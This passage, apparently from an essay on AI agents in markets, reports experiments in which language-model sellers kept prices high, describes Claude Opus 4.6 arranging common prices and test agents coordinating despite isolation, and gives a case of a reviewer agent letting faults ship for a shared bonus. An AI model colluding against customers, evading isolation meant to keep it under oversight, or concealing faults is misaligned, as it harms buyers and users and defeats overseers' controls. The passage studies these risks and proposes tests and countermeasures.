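The GPT sellers' prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. The sellers' low profit therefore does not mean that they competed. Their notes almost never mentioned cooperation or collusion, so a search for those words would have missed the highest prices in the experiment.

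Using different models did not reliably protect customers. Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than uniform ones, and the combination of Gemini and Claude was the most collusive of all. The market with one of each model had much lower prices, but the difference from uniform markets was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and used only one kind of market, so the ranking of the models may not hold elsewhere.

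Similar behaviour appears in other settings. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a study in which language-model firms divided up markets without communicating, each specialising in one product. It also describes work in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had arranged common prices with rival models in a contest between simulated vending businesses. The agents could message one another, so this was open price-fixing, but one report about one model does not show how common it is. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that test agents had coordinated even though they were meant to be isolated.

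Evidence from real markets is consistent with the experiments. According to Lee, a 2024 study by Assad and colleagues found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Such data cannot show exactly what the programs learned, but together with the experiments they suggest that high prices are a realistic risk of automated pricing, though not a certain result.

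### Deciding whose welfare counts

A designer has to say whose payoffs count before running any of the five tests, because that choice can determine whether a result is a pass or a failure. For example, a group of sellers that keeps its price at 1.93 after a price-cutting newcomer arrives is robust if only the sellers count, but has failed if customers count too. Tewolde likewise argues that evaluations should examine who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it.

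A larger group can increase the temptation to defect, which is bad for a shared test suite but good for customers when the group is a set of sellers keeping prices high. With two sellers at the high price, the most profitable price cut raises a seller's profit by about 22%. With four, cutting the price from 2.05 to 1.50 raises it by about 70%.

To test for collusion in a simulation, a designer can force one seller to cut its price for a few rounds. If the others cut theirs too and everyone later returns to the old price, the sellers are probably using retaliation to keep prices up. The designer should also compare prices with the competitive level where it is known, since Lee's GPT sellers charged too much without any stable agreement.

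Telling agents in the prompt not to collude may not be enough. Lee describes a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such a ban did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. A platform can also deny competing sellers some tools it would give teammates, such as private messages and contracts that depend on each other's prices.

Rivalry within a team can also protect outsiders. Two coding agents should normally share what they know about a fault. But if one reviews the other's work and both earn a bonus when it ships, both can gain by letting the fault reach users. Rewarding the reviewer for confirmed faults instead would remove this shared interest.
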